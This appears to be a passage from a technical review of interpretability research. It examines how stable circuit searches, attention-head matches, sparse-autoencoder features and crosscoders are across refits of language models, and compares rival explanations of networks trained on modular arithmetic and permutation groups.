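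Their search method, ACDC, tries removing connections one after another and discards those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. They set each model's threshold on the control condition and used it for all five conditions, which makes comparisons between conditions fair. Comparisons between models are less fair, because the thresholds ranged from 0.00025 to 0.0016 and the larger models' circuits matched their model's output less closely.

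The table shows how much the circuits overlapped, along with a measure called transfer efficiency, explained below.

| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

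The frequency of the words slightly affects which connections ACDC selects. Across the five models, circuits for the same frequency condition overlapped by only 0.013 to 0.032 more than circuits for different conditions, a statistically reliable difference. In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit for rarer words and one for common words share little more than a third of their connections, but two circuits for rarer words share hardly any more. A researcher who extracted only one circuit for each condition might therefore mistake the low overlap for evidence of two mechanisms.

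Each repeat used a new dataset, so the overlap within a condition reflects both the search and the choice of data, and the design cannot separate their effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not retrain the Pythia models, so their results do not cover retrained models.

They then tested whether the connections found in only one condition do anything specific to it. They started from the core of connections that appear in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the connections found only for rare words specifically handled rare words, adding them should raise accuracy mainly on rare words. They measured this with *transfer efficiency*, the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition that the connections came from. It was between 81% and 97%, so the added connections helped almost as much on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random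 connections raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

The condition-specific connections were also unstable. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three repeats, compared with 57–82% of the core connections.

In every model, the condition-specific connections helped their own condition more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which is some evidence of a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resampling, because it was not significant under zero or mean ablation. That argument is weak, because zero ablation left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare, and under mean ablation the transfer efficiency of Pythia-1.4b fell to 66%. Also, as they note about another result, a finding can be significant under one ablation and not under another without a real difference between the two ablations' results.

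Whole circuits also sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for less frequent words reached 92% accuracy on more frequent words, compared with 72% in the other direction. This is probably because the circuits for less frequent words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more frequent words. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency on that task was 94–99%.

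### Keeping whole components or single connections

A circuit's accuracy also depends on which connections the researcher keeps intact when testing it. Suppose a circuit includes one connection from an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. In edge-level evaluation, only that connection from the head carries its normal signal, while in source-level evaluation all the head's outgoing connections do, including those the search rejected.

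Bayat Makou and colleagues tried both kinds of evaluation on the core shared by all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, so it can make an incomplete circuit look almost complete. The inflation grew with model size, which means that comparing a small and a large model at source level would apply a much more lenient test to the large one.

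Converting a circuit from one level to the other also takes care. Geng and colleagues used benchmark circuits that specify which components to keep. They found that copying the listed connections could leave out signals that the original evaluation preserved, so they checked that each converted circuit gave the same outputs as the original.

### Why different circuits can compute the same thing

Suppose connections *a* and *b* carry the same signal to the same component, and either is enough to produce the behaviour. If ACDC tests *a* first, it discards *a*, because removing it barely changes the output while *b* is present. It then keeps *b*, because removing both would destroy the behaviour. If it had tested *b* first, it would have kept *a*. When the two connections are nearly equivalent, a small difference in the data can also determine which one ACDC keeps. The resulting circuits contain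 different connections but carry the same signal to the same component.

The condition-specific connections in the Pythia circuits look like near-ties of this kind. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked connections by EAP-IG score, 59–84% of the condition-specific ones ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. Most core connections ranked well above the cut-off.

If circuits use different routes for the same step, the connections they all share may not form a working circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections shared by all five conditions achieve only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections that appear in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. Comparing two networks only by what all their circuits share could therefore miss much of the mechanism.

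The shared connections also fit a known mechanism, the *induction head*, which is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b with the expected attention pattern on this task belong to the shared core. This does not show whether heads keep such roles across refits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions between conditions, replacing the activations at the final position with those from another condition. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. This is limited evidence, because the result is from the layer where the replacement worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in one model. By that layer, the activations probably contain the answer, whichever route produced it.

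Shared components don't guarantee a shared computation either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that the same attention head can keep its general role while carrying different signals for differently worded prompts.

### Checking that the tests can detect a difference

High transfer efficiency is informative only if the tests can also give low values, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and six of those relied on different components for each. Disabling attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately) had the opposite effect.

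They then ran the same search and transfer tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an average of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This makes the results for the copying task more credible, but the two rules were deliberately easy to tell apart, and the tests could still miss subtler differences. The researchers estimate that the transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also makes one decision about each connection for all positions in the text, so the circuits would not show whether two conditions use the same connection at different positions. Researchers who compare networks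 could include a similar control, using a pair they already know to differ.

### A stable circuit can still be one of many

Researchers can make a search much less sensitive to the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing search method on 1,000 random subsets of the data, deleting each example with probability p. They keep a component only if they can be confident that it appears in more than a share τ of such circuits. They then guarantee its place against any r changes to the dataset, where

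r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

If someone adds, removes or replaces r examples, a random subset is unaffected when the deletions remove all the affected examples, which happens with probability pʳ. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. As long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, the component still appears in most of the circuits, and solving for r gives the formula. For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. For Greater-Than, they used p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 50. That task had 100 prompts, so each subset contained one prompt on average and was quite likely to miss all 50 changes.

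The procedure gives very consistent results when it is repeated on the same network. Anani and colleagues ran it with 40 random seeds on ResNet-101, an image classifier, and the circuits for a given class of image had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The seeds determined only which examples the procedure deleted, and the classifier was the same every time, so this result is not evidence about refits.

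A different search method can produce a different stable circuit. Anani and colleagues tried three rules for scoring the components of ResNet-101. On ImageNet, the most accurate certified circuit under each rule kept about 34%, 50% and 59% of the components, so the three circuits differ. All three recognised their classes more accurately than the full network did. Anani and colleagues conclude that their circuits provably reflect the concept, but the proof covers only stability under changes to the data.

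A stable explanation may not be the only valid one, as the redundant connections *a* and *b* show. A search that always tries removing *a* first will always keep *b*, so its result is stable even though *a* would have worked as well. If the search instead keeps each of them half the time, neither reaches the threshold τ, and the certified circuit leaves out both, along with the step they perform.

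### What a sample of circuits shows about the full set

The 75 circuits took Bayat Makou and colleagues about 736 GPU-hours, so nobody is likely to list every valid circuit in a language model soon. Researchers have to work with samples, which are easy to overinterpret.

If three searches return three different circuits, the network has at least three, but this result is little evidence of how many more there are. Suppose each search is equally likely to return any of the 85 perfect circuits in the first XOR network. Three searches then have a 96% chance of returning three different circuits. With a million circuits, the chance would be almost 100%, so the researcher would most likely see three different circuits in either case.

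Similar caution applies to a connection that appears in every circuit found. If it belongs to a share q of the circuits that the search could return, n independent searches will all find it with probability qⁿ. With three searches, this probability is still 5% when q is only 0.37, so a connection found in all three could be missing from almost two-thirds of the circuits. Showing with 95% confidence that it belongs to at least 95% of them would take 59 searches that all find it.

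Incomplete lists can also make identical networks look different. Suppose two networks have the same 85 circuits, and the researcher collects 10 different ones from each at random. Her lists will share 1.2 circuits on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.06, although the index for the full sets is 1. If she searches one network more and collects 80 circuits from it, but still 10 from the other, the index rises to about 0.12 even though neither network has changed.

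The same search effort can find a smaller share of the explanations in a wider network, because wider networks tend to have far more of them, as the toy experiments showed. A thousand searches might find nearly all of a narrow network's explanations but only a tiny fraction of a wide one's.

To judge how complete her list is, the researcher can estimate the chance that the next search will find a new circuit. The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical estimate, divides the number of circuits found only once by the number of searches. If 10 circuits turned up only once in 1,000 searches, the chance is about 1%. If all 1,000 searches returned different circuits, the estimate is 100%, and her list is probably far from complete.

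A search that has gone a long time without finding new circuits may still have missed some that its method can't reach. To find some of these, a researcher can test each explanation found in network 1 directly in network 2, and vice versa. This can reveal shared explanations that the searches found in only one network, but she first has to decide which parts of one network correspond to which parts of the other.

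## Matching the parts of one network to the parts of another

Suppose one refit's circuit for a task uses head 3 in layer 2, while another refit's circuit uses head 6 in the same layer. The two heads may do the same job despite their different numbers, so a researcher has to match the parts of the two networks before comparing their explanations. Her choice of matching rule can change how similar the networks look.

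### Why parts and directions have no fixed labels

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes if each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, because later neurons still add up the same numbers. This is *permutation symmetry*. The attention heads in a layer have it too, because the layer sums their outputs. A model with eight layers of eight heads has 8! = 40,320 equivalent orderings per layer and about 7 × 10³⁶ in total. Training starts from random weights that favour no position, so head 3 in one refit is no more likely to correspond to head 3 in another than to any other head in that layer.

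Directions are arbitrary in a similar way. A transformer has a *residual stream*, a vector at each position in the text that every head and MLP reads from and adds its output to. Researchers often describe a feature as a direction in this space. Let x be a residual-stream vector, W a weight matrix that reads from it, and R an orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. If we replace x with Rx and W with WRᵀ, then

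(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. If we also multiply everything that the heads and MLPs write to the stream by R, the network's outputs stay the same. A feature that pointed along (1, 0) might now point along (0, 1). The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, so here it would be 0 even though nothing about the computation has changed.

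The neurons inside an MLP allow less freedom, because their activation function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would generally change the result. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, lists the symmetries of a small transformer. One can reorder its heads and neurons, multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, rotate the space inside each head, or rotate the residual stream. (The last of these requires first folding the weights of the normalisation steps into the neighbouring layers.)

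### Four ways to match parts

Most matching procedures start with a table of similarities between the parts of the two networks. For three heads in each, it might look like this:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The *best match* procedure pairs each head in network A with the most similar head in network B. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and no head matches B2. The average similarity is 0.88. If we start from network B instead, B1 and B2 both match A1, and the average is 0.80.

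*One-to-one assignment* uses every head once and maximises the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every pairing. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.35. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, would leave A2 with B2 and reduce the total to 2.05. If we require a similarity of at least 0.7, all three heads in network A have a counterpart under best match from network A, but only two do under one-to-one assignment.

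If one head in network B does what two heads do in network A, best match will show this by pairing both with it, while one-to-one assignment will pair only one. One-to-one assignment is better for testing whether the networks have the same set of parts, but it also needs a minimum similarity, because it matches every part even when the match is poor.

When directions may differ by a rotation, a researcher can first estimate the rotation with *orthogonal Procrustes*. She runs both networks on the same text and records their activations in two matrices, X₁ and X₂, with one row per token (a word or piece of a word). After subtracting each column's mean, she finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises the total squared difference between X₂R and X₁. The singular value decomposition X₂ᵀX₁ = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, R = UVᵀ. She can then match individual directions in the rotated space. Alternatively,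 she can compare the subspaces that two groups of features span. More flexible learned maps can align the activations more closely, but they can also make different networks look alike.

The fourth option is to match parts by *functional role*, meaning what they do on the same inputs. For example, two heads might match because they attend to the same words, or two neurons because they activate on the same sentences. Numbering and rotation don't affect these comparisons because both networks receive the same text. The comparisons may still be too coarse, since two heads that attend to the same word can copy different information from it.

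### Comparing classes of explanations

To compare explanations that mention different parts, a researcher also needs a relation, written e ~ f, that specifies when two explanations count as the same. It should be an *equivalence relation*, meaning that every explanation is equivalent to itself, that e ~ f implies f ~ e, and that e ~ f and f ~ g together imply e ~ g. Such a relation sorts the explanations into separate equivalence classes. The researcher can then compare the classes found in each network instead of the individual explanations.

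Suppose network 1 has two valid circuits, {1, 7} and {2, 7}, where heads 1 and 2 attend to the previous word and head 7 is an induction head. Network 2 has one valid circuit, {4, 9}, where head 4 attends to the previous word and head 9 is an induction head. The networks share no circuit if heads are matched by number, so the Jaccard index is 0. If circuits instead count as the same when their heads have the same roles, all three circuits fall into one class and the index is 1. A stricter relation might also depend on how strongly a head attends to the previous word. If heads 1 and 2 then fell into different classes, and head 4 matched only one of them, the index would be 0.5.

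The symmetries of a network also define an equivalence relation, in which e ~ f if some reordering or rotation of the network turns e into f. The relation is symmetric because every such change can be undone, and transitive because two changes in a row amount to another one. The reordering has to move the weights along with the labels, or every two-head circuit in a layer would be equivalent to every other. But refits are never exact reordered or rotated copies of each other, so none would match under this relation. Researchers therefore accept approximate matches, often requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

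Approximate matches do not form equivalence classes, because matching is not transitive. Suppose three features point at 0°, 40° and 80° in a plane. Neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so they match, but the first and third have a similarity of only 0.17. The number of distinct features is also unclear. If we go through the list and discard any feature that matches one we have kept, starting at 0° leaves two features and starting at 40° leaves one. We could restore transitivity by grouping all features connected by a chain of matches, but this would put two nearly perpendicular features in the same class. It is safer to report approximate matches as pairs, along with the cut-off used to define a match.

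### How well attention heads match across refits

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched attention heads across refits of 26 small GPT-style architectures. These came from 13 designs, each trained with two different optimisers. Twelve of the designs had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and either included MLPs or used only attention. The other had 12 layers. They trained 50 refits of each smaller architecture and five of each 12-layer one.

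They compared heads by their attention patterns, which record how much each token attends to each earlier one. For a head h in refit m and a head j in the same layer of refit n, let s̄(h, j) be the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. With N refits, the *stability* of h is

S(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σₙ≠ₘ maxⱼ s̄(h, j).

In other words, they found the best match for h in each of the other refits and averaged the similarities.

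In an 8-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layers were usually near the middle of the 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores slightly without changing the pattern.

Stability is based on the cosine similarity of attention patterns, so a stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. Suppose one head attends only to the current token and another attends equally to every token so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50, even though each head follows the same rule at both lengths. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts lengthened from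 5 to 50 tokens, and some of this fall may come from the measure itself.

Taking the best of several candidate matches raises any score by chance, and it also complicates the comparison between layers. Heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their own layer more than heads in the middle layers did. If a layer contains many similar heads, they can all match the same head in another refit and so all look stable. The lower scores in the middle layers could therefore partly reflect how distinctive those heads are. Matching heads one-to-one would help to check this.

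Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly during training, made refits more alike. When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from its other updates, stability rose clearly in the deeper models and in all the attention-only ones, but only slightly in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models' accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. Whether refits share heads may therefore depend on the training recipe, even among recipes that perform equally well.

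The residual stream seemed more stable across networks than the heads that write to it. The residual stream comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. CKA ignores rotations and summarises a whole layer, while the stability score compares individual heads, so the two scores are not on the same scale. Still, the result suggests that different sets of heads can produce similar information overall.

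Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads mattered more to performance in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern is real, a researcher who compares only the heads that match well may leave out some of the most important ones.

### Universal features as rotation classes

McCann proposes that features and circuits are universal as *rotation classes*. On this view, refits have the same features if a single rotation of the residual stream aligns them, even if the original directions differ. The evidence comes from a transformer with about 104,000 parameters trained on bracket sequences, and from nine refits of Pythia-70m.

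The main test used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry (or *latent*) is, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Researchers usually treat each latent as a feature. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia refit to another refit's activations, its reconstructions through most of the network were worse than always predicting the average activation. After a Procrustes rotation, the reconstructions explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations were about as far from the identity as random rotations, so the refits' original directions appear to be unrelated.

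Good reconstruction does not prove that the features match. In the bracket model, the same autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It explained about 98–99% of the variance in another refit's activations after rotation. The noise contains none of the network's features, so much of the reconstruction could come from aligning the mean and covariance of the activations.

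A better test is whether individual latents activate on the same text. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation between a latent's activity in the two refits from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44, but much of the activity still differs.

The evidence that circuits match is weaker. In the bracket model, McCann searched for reorderings and rotations that would align the refits' weights, but the remaining error was more than 250 times the threshold set in advance. The effects of removing components from one refit correlated only moderately (0.52–0.69) with the effects in another. Two refits can have similar activations up to a rotation and still produce them with different components.

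The decoder directions of autoencoders trained on different Pythia refits had an average best-match similarity of 0.91–0.93 without any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal. If a random rotation separated the refits, the best match among a few thousand directions in 512 dimensions would typically be below 0.2. The similarity may be high because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suspect that a shared seed affected an earlier comparison of autoencoders across layers of Gemma 2.

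### How much feature dictionaries vary within one network

Like circuit searches, autoencoders can give different results on a single network. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents within each pair, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

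If autoencoders trained on two different refits share 30% of their latents after correcting for any rotation, two autoencoders trained on the same refit might share no more than that. So, as with circuits, a researcher has to measure the overlap within each network before comparing networks.

Paulo and Belrose report that the shared fraction of latents was essentially unchanged when they used best match instead of one-to-one assignment. The type of autoencoder mattered more. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which penalises the total activity of their latents, were more consistent than TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents.

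The amount of training data is another source of variation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the autoencoder trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. They also point out that a latent's encoder and decoder directions can have the same best match even if neither is close to it.

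Under certain conditions, more data will provably make the dictionaries agree, apart from the order of their features. The most demanding condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. If several dictionaries with different features are tied for best, more data won't necessarily lead to just one of them.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which latents fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a match for each latent. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These latents look more stable than those in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and this one required only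 the decoder directions to match.

The unstable latents usually responded to surface details, such as fragments of words, and removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Individual unstable latents rarely recurred in other dictionaries, but as a group they occupied similar subspaces, since the main directions of variation among one dictionary's unstable latents captured much of the variation among another's.

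Gerasimov and colleagues used a toy model to show how this can happen. They generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread throughout the space and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well. In such cases, it makes sense to compare the subspaces and treat the individual directions as interchangeable.

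They do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The evidence from GPT-2 also has a weakness. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variation in arbitrary directions. Agreement among the first few directions is therefore more informative than agreement over the whole subspace.

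Reproducibility is still a useful check on whether features reflect what a network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although automated descriptions of the latents could score well.

### Comparing features across models of different sizes

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues correlated the activity of neurons in different language models and found evidence that some neurons are universal. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to compare. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared autoencoder latents instead in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

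Models of different sizes have residual streams of different dimensions, so the cosine similarity between their features is undefined. Lan and colleagues paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity on the same text correlated most with its own. They then used two measures that ignore rotation to test whether the paired latents had a similar geometric arrangement. The first, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of directions in each model that correlate best across the pairs. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares the distances between latents in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.

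For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. The pairing used only the latents' activity and the scores used only their decoder directions, so the pairing method alone does not explain the high SVCCA score.

However, the results support a shared arrangement only among selected features, not across the whole dictionaries. Lan and colleagues removed latents that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, required each pair to share a keyword among its five most activating tokens, and dropped cases where several latents had the same partner. This left 10–30% of the pairs in most comparisons. They report that removing the punctuation and spacing latents raised the scores significantly.

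The low RSA score of 0.195 also counts against a strict version of the rotation proposal for models of different sizes. A rotation preserves every distance, so the score would be 1 if the paired features differed only by a rotation. Poor pairings would also lower the score, but 0.195 is far below 1. SVCCA can give a higher score because it allows stretching as well as rotation.

### Shared features that look unique to one network

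A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for both networks, so researchers don't have to match two dictionaries after training. Each latent has a single activity level but two decoder directions, one for each network. If one direction shrinks to zero, researchers may conclude that the feature exists only in the other network.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for chat. Using a standard crosscoder, trained with an L1 penalty, they found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most failed a test of whether they were really specific to that model.

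The penalty can create false differences in two ways. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty may push its base direction all the way to zero, although that direction still helps to explain the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*. In *latent decoupling*, a chat-only latent represents a feature that other latents represent in the base model. The penalty doesn't discourage this because it is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. If a feature has activity f and a direction of length 1 in each model, the penalty is f × (1 + 1) = 2f for a shared latent and f + f = 2f for two latents, one for each model.

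To detect these errors, they took each supposedly chat-only latent and calculated how much of its chat direction would best reconstruct the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model's activations and divided the base result by the chat result. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. They also applied the test separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed, which helps distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.

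A crosscoder trained with a different rule, BatchTopK, largely avoided both problems. BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active at once and does not penalise the length of their directions. Splitting a shared feature into two latents then uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to chat, ranked them by how specific they looked, and split them in half. Adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that mattered.

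These experiments covered the middle layers of small models. Even with the better crosscoder, researchers cannot tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or made an existing one activate on different inputs, so a chat-only latent does not prove that the chat model has learned a new concept.

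## How the level of description changes the verdict in modular arithmetic

A researcher who has matched the parts of two networks still has to decide how much detail her explanations should include. Two networks can follow the same general procedure but carry out its steps differently. Small networks trained on modular addition and similar tasks are the best-studied example, because researchers have cited very similar networks as evidence both for and against universality.

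### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c.

Many trained networks place the numbers evenly around a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wₖa, sin wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Modulo 7, consecutive numbers are one-seventh of a turn apart at frequency 1 and two-sevenths apart at frequency 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found a transformer that seemed to add the two angles using identities such as

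cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

In this *Fourier algorithm*, each answer c gets the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. For 5 + 4 at frequency 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.62. At frequency 2, the answer 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score −0.22. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2.00 for the correct answer and 0.40 for 1 and 3, the next highest, so the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

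### One family of algorithms, many members

The numbers in modular addition form a *group* under that operation, meaning a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two elements. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation whose matrices are rotations.

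Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use a version of the Fourier algorithm for any group. In this algorithm, the network uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each group element. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is correct. They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. On average, a few representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the weights that read the inputs and produce the scores. In the S₅ network they examined most closely, removing the component of the hidden activations that matched the product in the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

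The networks differed, however, in which representations they used. Most of the 50 networks trained on S₅ used a one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional "standard" one. Others used different representations or more of them. All of these networks match if they only have to multiply matrices from some representation, but many do not if they must also use the same representations. Chughtai and colleagues therefore accepted weak universality and rejected the strong form.

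### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can also differ in the algorithm itself. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and seemed to use the Fourier algorithm, which they call the *Clock*. The other, in which they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, seemed to use a different algorithm, the *Pizza*.

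The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies on the line through the centre at half the summed angle, (a + b)/2 in units of wₖ. The network then doubles this angle using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

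|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

The Clock's score lacks the first factor. This factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 1 + 5. At frequency 2, it is 0.90 for 1 + 5, so a second circle at frequency 2 can compensate where the first is weak.

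Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in each network's embeddings. With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right (99.7% for the three main circles, according to a footnote). The ordinary network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

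They also defined *distance irrelevance*, which compares the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b to its overall variation. A low value means the score depends heavily on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they varied the strength of attention, networks changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

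Under this relation, two networks are the same only if they transform the circle in the same way, and a small change in architecture can make them differ. But the Clock and the Pizza cover only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. They left the rest for future work, so the two algorithms can't be taken as a complete list of solutions.

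### Rival explanations of the same kind of network

Zhong and colleagues compared different kinds of network, whereas Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, disputed how to explain the same kind. They copied Chughtai and colleagues' setup, trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues' explanation uses *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 120 reorderings of five objects split into five blocks of 24 according to which object comes first. They found that more than 99% of neurons received more uniform input within the cosets of some smaller group than across the whole group. In a typical neuron, the contributions from the two inputs cancel when their product puts, say, object 5 first. Enough of these neurons, for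 different objects and positions, together identify the product.

On this account, the scores resemble the trace formula only because the network counts how many cosets the product and each answer share. To test it, Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of the contributions from one input, which reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the sign for both inputs left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLUs with absolute values, which should make each neuron a cleaner detector of its coset, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

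The choice between these explanations also affects comparisons between networks. Stander and colleagues found circuits from different runs that used the same kind of coset but different representations. These circuits count as different if we describe them by representation and as the same if we describe them by coset.

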